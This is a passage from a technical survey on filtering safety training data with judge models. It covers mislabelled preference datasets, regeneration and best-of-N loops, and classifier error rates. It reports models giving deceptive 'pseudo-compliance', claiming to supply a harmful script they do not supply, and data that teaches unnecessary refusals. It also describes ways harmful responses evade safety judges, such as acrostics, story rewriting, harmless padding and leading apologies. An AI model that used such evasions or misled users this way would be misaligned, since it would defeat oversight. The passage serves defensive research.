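PKU-SafeRLHF, a large public dataset from Peking University, is the best-documented case, and it includes both kinds of label. *Safe RLHF* (2023), an earlier project that used the same approach, had annotators label each response safe or unsafe, then rank pairs of responses once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) likewise gives each of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs an absolute safety label, with three levels of severity for the unsafe ones, and ranks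 responses separately. The ranking can mislead when used without the absolute labels. The responses came from Llama models fine-tuned on general instructions, so a harmful prompt could easily draw two harmful responses, and the one ranked as less harmful would still be harmful.

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check 43,452 pairs from the dataset for dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. It labelled 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe. In one example, a user asks how to hide a licence plate to get free petrol. The chosen response discusses where to put the plate, while the rejected one only asks whether anything would help.

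Few of the labels appear to be truly inverted, although Kumar and colleagues call them "effectively inverted". By their counts, only 2.1% of the rejected responses were safe, and most of those were paired with a chosen response that was also safe. In roughly 140 pairs, or 0.3%, the chosen response was unsafe and the rejected one was safe. In about 82% of the pairs, both were unsafe. The annotators may have ranked those pairs correctly, but neither response would make a good training target. Kumar and colleagues kept the 6,962 pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

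An earlier audit seems to contradict this. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, ran the Beaver classifier, a judge model from the Peking University team, on the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF and in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences. Kumar and colleagues audited HH-RLHF too, and the two audits put the datasets in opposite order:

| Preferred responses labelled unsafe | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
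|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, Beaver classifier | 8.03% | 33.88% |
| Kumar and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 82.2% | 6.6% |

A stricter judge would have raised both percentages, so strictness alone can't explain the reversal. The audits differed in data and criterion. Duan and colleagues used an older release of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 330,000 pairs. Kumar and colleagues cite the 2024 release and don't explain how they selected their pairs. They took only single-turn conversations from HH-RLHF. According to Duan and colleagues, the Beaver classifier also flags non-violent unethical behaviour and controversial or political topics, which GPT-4o-mini's instructions did not mention. This difference might explain some of the gap for HH-RLHF.

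It doesn't explain the gap for PKU-SafeRLHF, where the 8% is hard to reconcile with other figures in the same paper. The dataset's labels mark both responses as unsafe in 47.08% of pairs, so nearly half of the preferred responses were unsafe. The Beaver classifier also flagged 40.71% of all responses. If it flagged only 8% of the preferred ones, it must have flagged about 73% of the others, but it flagged only 46.65% of the responses labeled unsafe. The 8% probably describes a different sample.

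The dataset's own figure of 47% is a better estimate for the older release. The newer pairs may be more harmful, or GPT-4o-mini may have been stricter than the annotators. The second explanation seems less likely, because when Kumar and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with human labels on 200 other responses, 13 of its 14 errors were harmful responses it failed to flag. Either way, a developer who used every chosen response as a training target would train the student on a lot of harmful text.

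HH-RLHF has a different problem. Kumar and colleagues found that "rejected" often means less helpful there, and GPT-4o-mini labelled 87.2% of the rejected responses safe. In one example, a user asks for a senator's home address, and the response that begins with "Sure" is chosen over the one that declines to give it.

The remedy is to require an absolute label as well as a relative one. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) gives each response a risk score and applies two filters. The scores of the two responses must differ by more than a set margin, and the preferred response must score below a fixed ceiling. Suppose two responses score 0.9 and 0.6. Their difference exceeds a margin of 0.2, but the better response is above a ceiling of 0.3, so the developer drops the pair.

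*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on one of its open models, describes a similar rule. For a harmful prompt, the chosen response must be safe and the rejected one unsafe. For a safe prompt, the rejected response is an unnecessary refusal, so the model also learns that refusing can be wrong. Filters like these can discard most of the data. Kumar and colleagues kept only 16% of their PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 8% of those from HH-RLHF.

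### Borderline responses

All four definitions accept a plain refusal, but they disagree about many of the responses between a refusal and a full set of instructions. This table compares them using the earlier case of the user who asks how to read his sister's text messages without her finding out. In this example, the written policy forbids instructions for secretly monitoring another person, and the response used for comparison is the harmful reply from the previous section, which told him to wait for an unlocked phone and mark the messages as unread. "Yes" means that the response counts as harmless by that definition.

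| Response | Refuses | Follows the policy | Gives no material help | Safer than the earlier reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Wait until she leaves her phone unlocked. But this would be a serious breach of her trust." | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| "Open the Hidden Inbox app and type in her name." (No such app exists.) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Ask her to link your phone to her messaging account." | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

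The relative definition accepts everything here, because the earlier reply was so bad.

The second response gives partial help with a warning. The warning, even if sincere, doesn't make the advice less useful. Kumar and colleagues describe a real case in which a version of Llama-3-8B was asked for a script to spread malware. It wrote a short program for listing and deleting files, with a note saying it was for educational purposes only. They counted this as a violation of their policy despite the note. The note makes no difference by the standard of material help either, but the case for calling the response harmful is weaker by that standard, since the program has no means of spreading and a beginner could have written it.

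The answer about the imaginary app only looks compliant. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) calls this "pseudo-compliance" and reports many examples. The researchers took models that readily complied with harmful requests and trained them without showing them any refusals. The training signal came from probes, small classifiers that use a model's hidden states to estimate whether its response is harmful. Harmfulness fell substantially, yet GPT-5-mini classified at most 1% of responses from the best versions as explicit refusals, so a judge that looked only for refusals would have marked nearly all of them as unsafe.

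When asked for a script to mine cryptocurrency on a hijacked computer, one of these models said it was providing one. The code set some mining options but contained nothing to take over a computer. A response like this gives no material help, but it would still be a poor training target. It would teach the student to open with "Here is a script", and a more capable student may then write one that works. It also misleads the user about what they received.

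The advice to ask the sister answers a different question, as DeepAlign's targets can. The models trained with probes did this too, and sometimes strayed much further from the request. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The researchers class this as a soft refusal because the model reinterprets the request without declining it. They put coherent text on an unrelated topic in a separate category.

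A judge that checks only for harm would accept the fajita response. OpenAI's reward is less likely to favour it, because a response that ignores what the user wanted should get a low helpfulness score (h) even when its safety score (s) is 1. On OpenAI's testing scale, an irrelevant answer scores 1 for helpfulness, the same as a bare refusal.

Gibberish can pass a check for harm because no one could use it to hurt anybody, but a student model trained on it would learn to write gibberish too. The models trained with probes often produced repeated words, stray symbols or almost nothing, and this disrupted text made up a large share of the responses from one of them, Mistral 7B.

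## Generating again until the judge accepts

Whichever definition of harm a developer adopts, the judge will reject some responses. The developer can then drop the prompt or have the author model try again. A regeneration loop keeps trying until a draft passes. It needs a retry limit, K, because for some prompts no draft may ever pass:

```
for each prompt x:
    repeat up to K times:
        y = a new draft from the author model
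        if the judge labels y harmless:
            save (x, y) as a training example
            go to the next prompt
    if no draft passed, drop x
```

With K = 1, the developer discards a prompt after a single rejection. A higher K saves more prompts. A target that passed on the fifth draft faced the same check as one that passed on the first, but it is usually less safe, because the prompts that need five drafts tend to be the ones for which the author mostly writes harmful responses.

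### How much harm passes the judge

For a single prompt, let h be the chance that a draft is harmful. Let m be the judge's miss rate, the chance that it accepts a harmful draft, and f its false-alarm rate, the chance that it rejects a harmless one. Each draft then has one of four outcomes:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful draft | hm | h(1 − m) |
| Harmless draft | (1 − h)(1 − f) | (1 − h)f |

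The loop throws away everything in the right-hand column and draws again. If every new draft faces the same three probabilities, the chance that any one draft passes is

a = hm + (1 − h)(1 − f)

and the share of accepted drafts that are harmful is

residual harm = hm / (hm + (1 − h)(1 − f))

If the judge accepts each draft with probability a and there is no retry limit, the loop takes 1/a drafts on average, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six.

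Suppose m = 0.2 and f = 0.05. These are invented rates, and the next section turns to measured ones.

| Chance that a draft is harmful (h) | Residual harm | Average number of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4% | 1.07 |
| 0.6 | 24% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 80% | 4.2 |

The numbers are easier to understand as odds. The odds that an accepted draft is harmful are

h/(1 − h) × m/(1 − f)

The second factor is about 0.21 here, so the judge cuts the odds of harm by a factor of nearly five, whatever the prompt. At h = 0.02, the odds fall from 1:49 to about 1:230. At h = 0.95, they fall from 19:1 to about 4:1.

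Even if a much better judge missed only 5% of harmful drafts, half of the drafts it accepted for such a prompt (h = 0.95) would still be harmful. To reduce that share to 1%, the judge could miss no more than about one harmful draft in 2,000.

K does not appear in the formula for residual harm, so for a single prompt, more retries make the accepted draft neither safer nor more dangerous. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves an equivalent result for systems that generate many solutions to a problem and submit one that a checker accepts. In the notation used here, the chance of ending up with a harmless target is

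(1 − residual harm) × (1 − (1 − a)^K)

More retries push the second factor towards 1 but do nothing to the first, which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling.

A better author can therefore improve results beyond what extra retries can. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this with short programming problems. They had models retry until their code passed a benchmark's limited tests, then used a longer set of hidden tests to find which of the passing programs were wrong. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. Likewise, an author with h = 0.1 and no judge would produce fewer harmful targets than an author with h = 0.6 and the judge above.

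### Regenerating or discarding

A real dataset mixes easy and hard prompts. Suppose 900 prompts are plain questions, like the one about reading a sister's messages, and the author rarely answers them harmfully (h = 0.02). Another 100 are jailbreaks that usually work on the author (h = 0.95). With no judge, 113 of the 1,000 targets (11.3%) would be harmful. The table shows the results with the same judge as before.

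| Drafts allowed per prompt | Targets kept | Hard prompts kept | Harmful targets | Residual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (discard after one rejection) | 865 | 24 | 23 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 955 | 56 | 48 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 993 | 93 | 79 | 7.9% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 100 | 84 | 8.4% |

Unlimited regeneration leaves more than three times the share of harmful targets that discarding does, and is only modestly better than having no judge. The judge is equally accurate in every row, but discarding works better because a rejection is evidence that the prompt is hard as well as that the draft is harmful. Discarding removes most of the hard prompts, while regeneration keeps all of them and accepts a harmful draft for 80.

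Of the targets that pass on the first attempt, 2.6% are harmful, compared with 20% of those that pass on the second and 64% of those that pass on the third. A developer who has already run a loop can therefore record the attempt on which each target passed and send the late ones to a human reviewer.

Stroebl and colleagues saw the same pattern in code, where the false positive rate rose with the number of attempts. Models solved easy problems quickly, so later attempts were mostly at hard ones. Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B treated 58% of problems as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures imply that 16% of programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong, 42% on the second, and 58% on the third.

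They also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does more damage than a correct one does good. When it did four times as much, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. When the cost was high enough, it was better not to try at all. The same reasoning can set K for safety data. In the example above, second drafts add about four harmless targets for every harmful one. If one harmful target undoes the benefit of ten harmless ones, the developer should stop after the first draft. (A later section covers what harmful targets actually do to the student.)

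Working with averages can hide the problem. The average h in the example is 0.113, and putting that into the formula gives a residual harm of 2.6%. This is correct for discarding but less than a third of the true figure for unlimited regeneration. Iyengar gives a similar example from mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average problem 27% of the time, and its chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries was 61%. That chance would have been 96% if all problems were equally hard, but the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

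The invented mixture is probably harsher than most real ones. Gupta and colleagues, whose experiment with 64 responses to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts appeared earlier, published the spread for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Share of a prompt's 64 drafts labelled harmful | Number of prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 2,607 |
| Above 0 but under 5% | 741 |
| 5% to under 20% | 841 |
| 20% to under 60% | 567 |
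| 60% or more, but not all | 239 |
| All | 5 |

These shares come from judge models, so they only approximate h. If we set h to the middle of each of the narrower bands in the published data and keep m = 0.2 and f = 0.05, unlimited regeneration would leave about 4.2% harmful targets, while discarding would leave about 2.3%. The gap is smaller than before, but the rate under regeneration is still almost twice as high. More than half of the harmful targets under regeneration would come from the 244 prompts in the last two rows, which make up 5% of all prompts.

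Gupta and colleagues' procedure resembles regeneration with a limit of 64 drafts. They picked a target at random from the drafts that passed, which gives the same residual harm as taking the first one. They trained on the hardest half of the prompts, where about 16% of the targets would be harmful at the invented error rates. Their vote of three judges was probably much more accurate than those rates imply, since the training made the model much harder to attack. But the same three judges measured the improvement, so they could have missed the same kinds of harm both times.

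### What discarding costs

Discarding also has a serious drawback: the student sees few of the requests it is most likely to get wrong. In the example, discarding keeps only 24 of the 100 hard prompts, and only five of those have a harmless target. Unlimited regeneration keeps all 100, with 20 harmless targets and 80 harmful ones.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (*GR-SAP*, 2026) measured how much this can matter. They wanted to stop models from becoming less safe when developers fine-tune them on ordinary tasks, such as mathematics or medical questions. Each model wrote its own safety prompts and answered them, and WildGuard flagged the unsafe answers, typically less than 10%. The researchers discarded the flagged examples in one version of the data, and in the other they showed the model each of those prompts again, adding "The above request is harmful. Please refuse it." They then mixed the safety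 data with the task data, at one part in ten.

| Safety data | Harmful responses, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmful responses, OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28% | 0.95% |
| Flagged answers left in | 5.99% | 0.57% |
| Flagged answers discarded | 4.99% | 0.55% |
| Flagged answers replaced with refusals | 0.58% | 0.50% |

Replacing rejected responses made Llama much safer, while discarding them helped little. OLMo2 was already so safe that neither made much difference. Fang and colleagues conclude that models learn most from the hard prompts. That is probably right, but they also deliberately let hard prompts make up as much as half of the safety data, so the gain partly reflects how many were included. WildGuard both filtered the data and scored the results, which may make the method look better than it is.

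Unlike plain regeneration, replacing a rejected answer this way gives the author a new instruction, which lowers h. Suppose the instruction cuts h to 0.02 for every prompt whose first draft failed, and the judge checks the new drafts too. The 1,000-prompt example would then keep all of its prompts, and about 2.3% of its targets would be harmful, slightly less than with discarding. Nearly all of those harmful targets would be first drafts that the judge wrongly accepted, which no rule for handling rejections can fix.

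The drawback is more refusals, some of them unnecessary. Of the 135 first drafts that the judge rejects in the example, about 44 are harmless, and the new instruction would replace those with refusals too. One of Fang and colleagues' examples of an unsafe response is Llama agreeing to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. A student that trains on the replacement learns to refuse such requests from novelists. Fang and colleagues measured harm and accuracy on the ordinary tasks, but not over-refusal.

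When the student never writes a safe draft for a prompt, Gupta and colleagues suggest having a stronger safety-trained model write a response. The student would then rephrase it in its own style, and the same judges would check the result. Gupta and colleagues have not tested this, but it would also lower h, the source of the problem, and unlike Fang and colleagues' instruction, it would not require a refusal.

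### Why accepted responses drift towards refusals

False alarms also change the data without any special instruction, because a judge flags some harmless responses more often than others. It will rarely flag "I can't help with that," but is more likely to flag a harmless overview of how people break into phones, which shares much of its vocabulary with a harmful answer.

Suppose half of the author's harmless drafts are refusals, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01, and half are substantive answers, with a rate of 0.3. The judge accepts 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 of the harmless drafts as refusals and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 as substantive answers. The substantive share of the accepted harmless drafts is

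0.35 / (0.35 + 0.495) = 41%

down from 50%. Regeneration hides this loss, because every prompt still ends up with a target and the dataset stays the same size. With discarding, the developer would at least notice that sensitive but legitimate questions were disappearing.

The harmful drafts that the judge accepts are concentrated among the substantive answers, because harmful drafts are nearly always substantive. With h = 0.6, m = 0.2 and the false-alarm rates above, about 26% of all accepted drafts are harmful, but the figure is 46% among those that aren't refusals. A student trained on this data could plausibly learn that the alternative to refusing is to give harmful help.

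Lowering the judge's threshold for calling an answer harmful catches more harmful answers but also rejects more useful ones. Checking refusals and substantive answers separately would show a developer which effect is larger, whereas a single false-alarm rate of about 0.16 for the whole set would hide both.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas use constant error rates for the judge, but these rates probably vary with the prompt. Gupta and colleagues' counts are hard to reconcile with the invented rates. A judge that missed 20% of harmful drafts would flag all 64 drafts for a prompt less than once in a million times, even if all of them were harmful, yet this happened for five prompts. A judge with a 5% false-alarm rate would almost always flag at least one of 64 harmless drafts, but 2,607 prompts drew no flags. Their vote was evidently far more accurate than the invented judge on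 these extreme prompts. It may have been less accurate on prompts for which it flagged only some drafts, since those drafts could include more borderline cases.

The miss rate on hard prompts matters most. If the judge in the 1,000-prompt example missed 5% of harmful drafts on the jailbreaks instead of 20%, 5.4% of the targets would be harmful after unlimited regeneration. If it missed 40% on the jailbreaks and 10% on the plain questions, 9.1% of the targets would be harmful. Iyengar found that judges' accuracy varies with the difficulty of the task, and that pooling their error rates across tasks biases the predictions.

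It is also doubtful that the drafts are independent. An author may write nearly the same response every time, and a consistent judge will then keep rejecting it, so the retries achieve nothing. Some developers might pass the judge's objection back to the author, which should make the next draft less harmful. But the feedback could also help the author write a draft that avoids the objection while keeping the harm, and then m would rise as h fell.

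A developer who distrusts a single verdict might ask the judge several times and take a majority vote. This works if the errors are random but can backfire if they are not. Suppose the judge has a 60% chance of accepting each draft in one third of the harmful drafts, and never accepts the rest. The miss rate for a single verdict is 0.2, as before. With enough votes, every draft in that third passes, and the miss rate rises to 0.33. At h = 0.6, residual harm would rise from 24% to 33%, even if voting eliminated false alarms.

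Applied to safety data, Iyengar's condition is that voting raises residual harm exactly when it increases the acceptance of harmful drafts by a larger factor than the acceptance of harmless ones. Real judge models met the equivalent condition on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, so switching to another judge often repeated the mistake. A later section covers errors that author and judge share.

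On many prompts, including most of Gupta and colleagues' jailbreaks, a safety-trained author rarely writes anything harmful, so the loop seldom runs more than once and is nearly harmless. But a low average rate of harmful responses does not help with the few prompts on which the author usually fails, and these are the prompts the loop retries most often to keep.

### Taking the highest-scored draft

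Some judges give a score instead of a yes or no. The developer can then generate N drafts for each prompt and keep the one with the best score, a method often called best-of-N. This makes the result depend on how the judge scores drafts at the very top of its scale, even though the method seems more careful than taking the first draft that passes.

For the earlier prompt with h = 0.6, the judge accepts 20% of harmful drafts and 95% of harmless ones. Suppose it gives its top score to 10% of harmful drafts, perhaps long answers surrounded by warnings, but to only 5% of harmless ones. The developer keeps the highest-scored draft if it passes and breaks ties at random.

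| Drafts compared | Chance that the chosen draft is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 8 | 44% |
| 32 | 71% |
| Very many | 75% |

The more drafts there are to compare, the more likely the judge is to overrate at least one harmful draft. Taking the first accepted draft would leave the figure at 24% throughout.

The opposite can also happen. If the judge gave its top score to half of the harmless drafts and only one in 1,000 of the harmful ones, choosing the best of very many drafts would leave about 0.3% harmful. Iyengar proves that as the number of drafts grows, the accuracy of this method approaches the judge's accuracy on the drafts it scores highest, and notes that only data can show whether this is higher or lower than its accuracy on all the drafts it accepts. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes earlier work in which best-of-N could stop improving as N grew,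 and a form of rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects each draft individually, eased the problem.

Testing the judge on a mixed collection of prompts can overstate how well it chooses between drafts for the same prompt. A judge may score all responses to easy prompts high and all responses to hard ones low, which separates good responses from bad overall but doesn't help to pick the better draft. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, a correct repair outscored a wrong one 79% of the time when the two could come from different tasks, but 75% when they came from the same task.

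### Deliberative alignment's filter

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models, beginning with o1, to reason about its safety policies before answering. A reasoning model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, without any safety data, writes the fine-tuning examples with access to the policy. A judge that can also read the policy filters them, and the student trains on the remaining examples without the policy text. Safe-completion training later made its fine-tuning data the same way.

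Showing the policy to the author should lower h, which matters here because the author has had no safety training and might otherwise comply with many harmful requests. Showing it to the judge should lower both m and f, since a judge given the rule can distinguish a permitted overview from forbidden instructions.

The filter discards examples, so it should avoid the build-up of hard prompts that a loop produces, but it loses some of those prompts. Yuan and colleagues say it removes examples with unsafe answers, but the training target includes both the reasoning and the answer. A model might work through dangerous details in its reasoning before it declines, so a developer who copies the method should check both parts.

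OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless prompts. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the filter contributed.

After fine-tuning, OpenAI uses the same judge to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. Reusing the judge saves effort, but its errors can then affect both stages of training. If the judge overrates a certain kind of harmful answer, examples of it can pass the filter into the fine-tuning data, and reinforcement learning can then reward the student for producing more. Using a different judge for the second stage, with the same policy, would catch some of these answers if that judge did not make the same mistakes.

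## How often judge models are wrong

The examples in the last section used an invented judge that misses 20% of harmful responses and rejects 5% of harmless ones. Measured error rates vary widely. WildGuard, the judge model that filtered DeepAlign's data, missed 2% of the harmful responses in one published test and 77% in another. Much of this variation comes from which responses the researchers tested and which definition of harm they used, so a judge's error rate is hard to interpret without those details.

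### Measuring a judge's errors

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its labels with human labels, which they treat as correct. Suppose people read 1,000 responses and find 50 harmful ones, and a judge then labels the same responses.

| | Judge labels it harmful | Judge labels it harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People label it harmful | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| People label it harmless | 10 | 940 | 950 |

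The judge labels 30 of the 50 harmful responses safe, a miss rate of 60%, and flags 10 of the 950 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of about 1%. It labels 960 of the 1,000 responses correctly, an accuracy of 96%.

If 5% of drafts are harmful, a judge can be 96% accurate and still miss most of the harmful ones. Labelling every draft harmless would be 95% accurate. Safety-trained models write few harmful drafts, so accuracy is usually a poor measure of how well a judge filters their work.

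Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the people assigned labels at random, each in their actual proportions. In the example, people label 5% of responses harmful and the judge labels 3%. By chance they would agree on 0.05 × 0.03 + 0.95 × 0.97 = 92.3% of responses, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the program that labels everything harmless gets 0.

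Kappa is more informative than accuracy, but it also depends on the mix of responses. A hypothetical judge that misses 10% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones gets a kappa of 0.85 if half the responses are harmful, but 0.61 if only 5% are. Kappa also doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. *MHSafeEval* (2026) tested chatbots acting as counsellors, using a judge that agreed with clinical experts on 78% to 87% of replies. Its kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, but it caught more than 91% of the harmful replies. Most of the replies were harmful, and the figures imply that the judge also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If used to filter training data, it would discard many harmless replies but let through less than 9% of the harmful ones, compared with 10% for the hypothetical judge, which has a higher kappa.

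### Prompted models and trained classifiers

One kind of judge is a general-purpose model with a prompt that explains what to look for. An influential early example is the GPT-4 judge in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 received the developer's usage policy, the harmful request, the response and scoring rules. It had to explain its reasoning and then score the response from 1 (declining or steering the conversation elsewhere) to 5 (doing everything the user asked).

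Cheaper tools did much worse. Searching for words typical of refusals, a common method at the time, marked one set of instructions for attacking a website as safe because the response ended by calling such attacks illegal and unethical. Qi and colleagues also ran OpenAI's moderation service, one of the graders in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, on responses from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that they had deliberately made harmful. The service flagged 10.3% of them, whereas GPT-4 gave 88.8% the top score for harm. The service looks mainly for toxic or explicit language, so it can miss harmful responses that are politely worded, such as a guide to smuggling.

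To check GPT-4's scores, four of the researchers scored 400 responses themselves, 100 each. Their agreement with GPT-4, measured by kappa, was 0.539 on the five-point scale and 0.792 once they reduced the scores to harmful or harmless. They had sampled the responses so that each of GPT-4's five scores was equally common, so the sample had a far higher share of harmful responses than a typical filter receives. They had first practised on 100 shared examples, and GPT-4's explanations helped them settle three of their seven main disagreements, which may have brought their later scores slightly closer to GPT-4's.

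The other kind of judge is a classifier, usually a smaller language model trained to label harm. Meta's Llama Guard sorts prompts and responses into hazard categories that the user can change. WildGuard labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Classifiers like these need little compute per draft, so they can be run on millions of drafts.

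Judge models' scores depend heavily on the test. For detecting harmful responses, *WildGuard* (2024) reports F1 scores between 64.2 and 94.7 on four test sets. F1 combines the share of harmful responses that a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. Three people labelled each item in WildGuard's own test set, and the researchers dropped items on which no two of them agreed. Dropping them makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but removes some of the hardest cases.

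Classifiers that flag similar shares of responses can also disagree about which ones to flag, and comparing only the totals would miss this. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Llama Guard, WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 14%, 20% and 17% of responses, respectively. Agreement between Llama Guard and WildGuard, measured by kappa, was 0.66, and ShieldGemma's agreement with each of them was below 0.5.

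### Misses on disguised requests

The largest recent measurement of misses is in Chinese. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 538 risky queries and disguised them in 21 ways, such as role-play, codes and translation exercises. Four large Chinese models gave 35,508 responses to the disguised queries, and seven classifiers labelled each response. About 20% of the responses with a clear label were unsafe, so a program that called everything safe would be 79.9% accurate. The last row shows this baseline for comparison.

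| Judge | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 36.5% | 12.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, doubtful responses counted as unsafe | 39.8% | 14.9% | 80.1% |
| MD-Judge | 53.2% | 7.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, doubtful responses counted as safe | 54.6% | 6.8% | 83.6% |
| PolyGuard | 56.5% | 68.9% | 33.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.9% | 8.1% | 82.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 74.3% | 5.7% | 80.7% |
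| WildGuard | 76.9% | 3.1% | 82.1% |
| Everything called safe | 100% | 0% | 79.9% |

Six of the seven judges have fairly high accuracy, but none beats the program in the last row by as much as four percentage points. Even the best of them misses more than a third of the unsafe responses. Qwen3Guard has a third label for doubtful cases, and treating those as unsafe cuts its miss rate by about 15 points but more than doubles its false alarms. A developer who has the resources to regenerate flagged responses would probably accept that trade.

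These miss rates are probably higher than most developers would see, because about a quarter of the unsafe responses were acrostics or answers to acrostics, and every judge missed most of these. In the acrostics, the first characters of successive lines spell out the harmful content. Yang and colleagues' figures imply that, without these responses, YuFeng-XGuard would miss between 16% and 23% of unsafe responses, but WildGuard would still miss more than two-thirds.

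The policy was also broad. One response labelled unsafe was a faithful translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures. YuFeng-XGuard labelled it safe, and many people would agree. Most of the reference labels came from models. Three strong models labelled every response, a fourth reviewed their disagreements, and three experts inspected between 20% and 80% of the cases, checking more where the models had disagreed. Some of the "misses" may therefore be errors in the reference labels, or differences over what counts as harm.

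### Sensitivity to writing style

WildGuard's much better result comes from *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), which tested four classifiers on 100 English responses, half of them labelled harmful by a majority of three human annotators. A language model then rewrote each response as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story. A human annotator labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting almost never changed whether a response was harmful.

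| Judge | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, as a story | False-alarm rate, original | False-alarm rate, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Three of the four judges missed more harmful content when it was written as a story. Bulleted lists made little difference, and the news style mainly affected the HarmBench classifier, whose miss rate doubled to 24%. Many jailbreaks ask for fiction, so the author model may well write a harmful draft in the style these judges handle worst.

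With only 50 harmful responses, each miss adds two percentage points to the miss rate. WildGuard's 2% is a single miss, and its true miss rate on such responses could plausibly be as high as 10%. The HarmBench classifier's rise from 6 misses to 18 is much less likely to be due to chance.

If the measured rates are right, the formula in the last section implies that a judge with WildGuard's rates on the original English responses would cut the odds that an accepted draft is harmful by a factor of 44. With WildGuard's rates on the disguised Chinese queries, the judge would cut those odds by a factor of only 1.3.

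Eiras and colleagues also tried to fool the judges. When they put harmless text before and after each harmful response, WildGuard missed all 50 and Llama Guard 3 missed 28%, while the HarmBench classifier did no worse than before. But when they added a long enough harmless text only at the end, the HarmBench classifier's miss rate reached 94%. An author model might produce something similar by accident if it buried one dangerous detail in a long, mostly sensible answer. Safe completions are more likely than refusals to have that form.

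An apology can mislead a judge too. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 general-purpose models on choosing the safer of two responses. In one test, the two responses were identical except that one began by apologizing and saying the chatbot could not respond. The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the version with the apology. GPT-4o's net preference for it was 83 percentage points. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology.

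The effect was much smaller when the responses differed. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took pairs of responses from two different models, added the apology to all of one model's responses, and measured the change in how often that model won. The largest change was 15 points, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and for nine of the 11 judges the win rate moved up or down by more than two points. The order of the two responses had a larger effect, of up to 29 points. Longer wording had little effect, though researchers often suspect judges of favouring it.

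These tests compared responses, so they don't give a miss rate for a judge that labels one response at a time. They are more relevant to methods that rank drafts, such as best-of-N or SHARD's filter. A developer can remove most of the order effect by asking the judge twice with the responses swapped, but the effect of apologies has no equally simple fix. Some judges may have learned that an apology usually means a refusal, in which case they would favor a harmful draft that opens with one.

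Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that the judge models that agreed most with people were not necessarily the least affected by details such as an apology. Safe responses in ordinary data often begin with an apology, so a judge can score well by relying on it, and the error appears only when someone separates the apology from the refusal.

### Jailbreaks and false alarms

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected 6,642 human labels, reports the worst results. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and gave them to four models with one billion to 32 billion parameters. They sent some requests undisguised and used four jailbreak methods on the others. People scored the responses from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or higher, meaning at least partial compliance, counted as harmful. The researchers then tested four classifiers on a subset with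 equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

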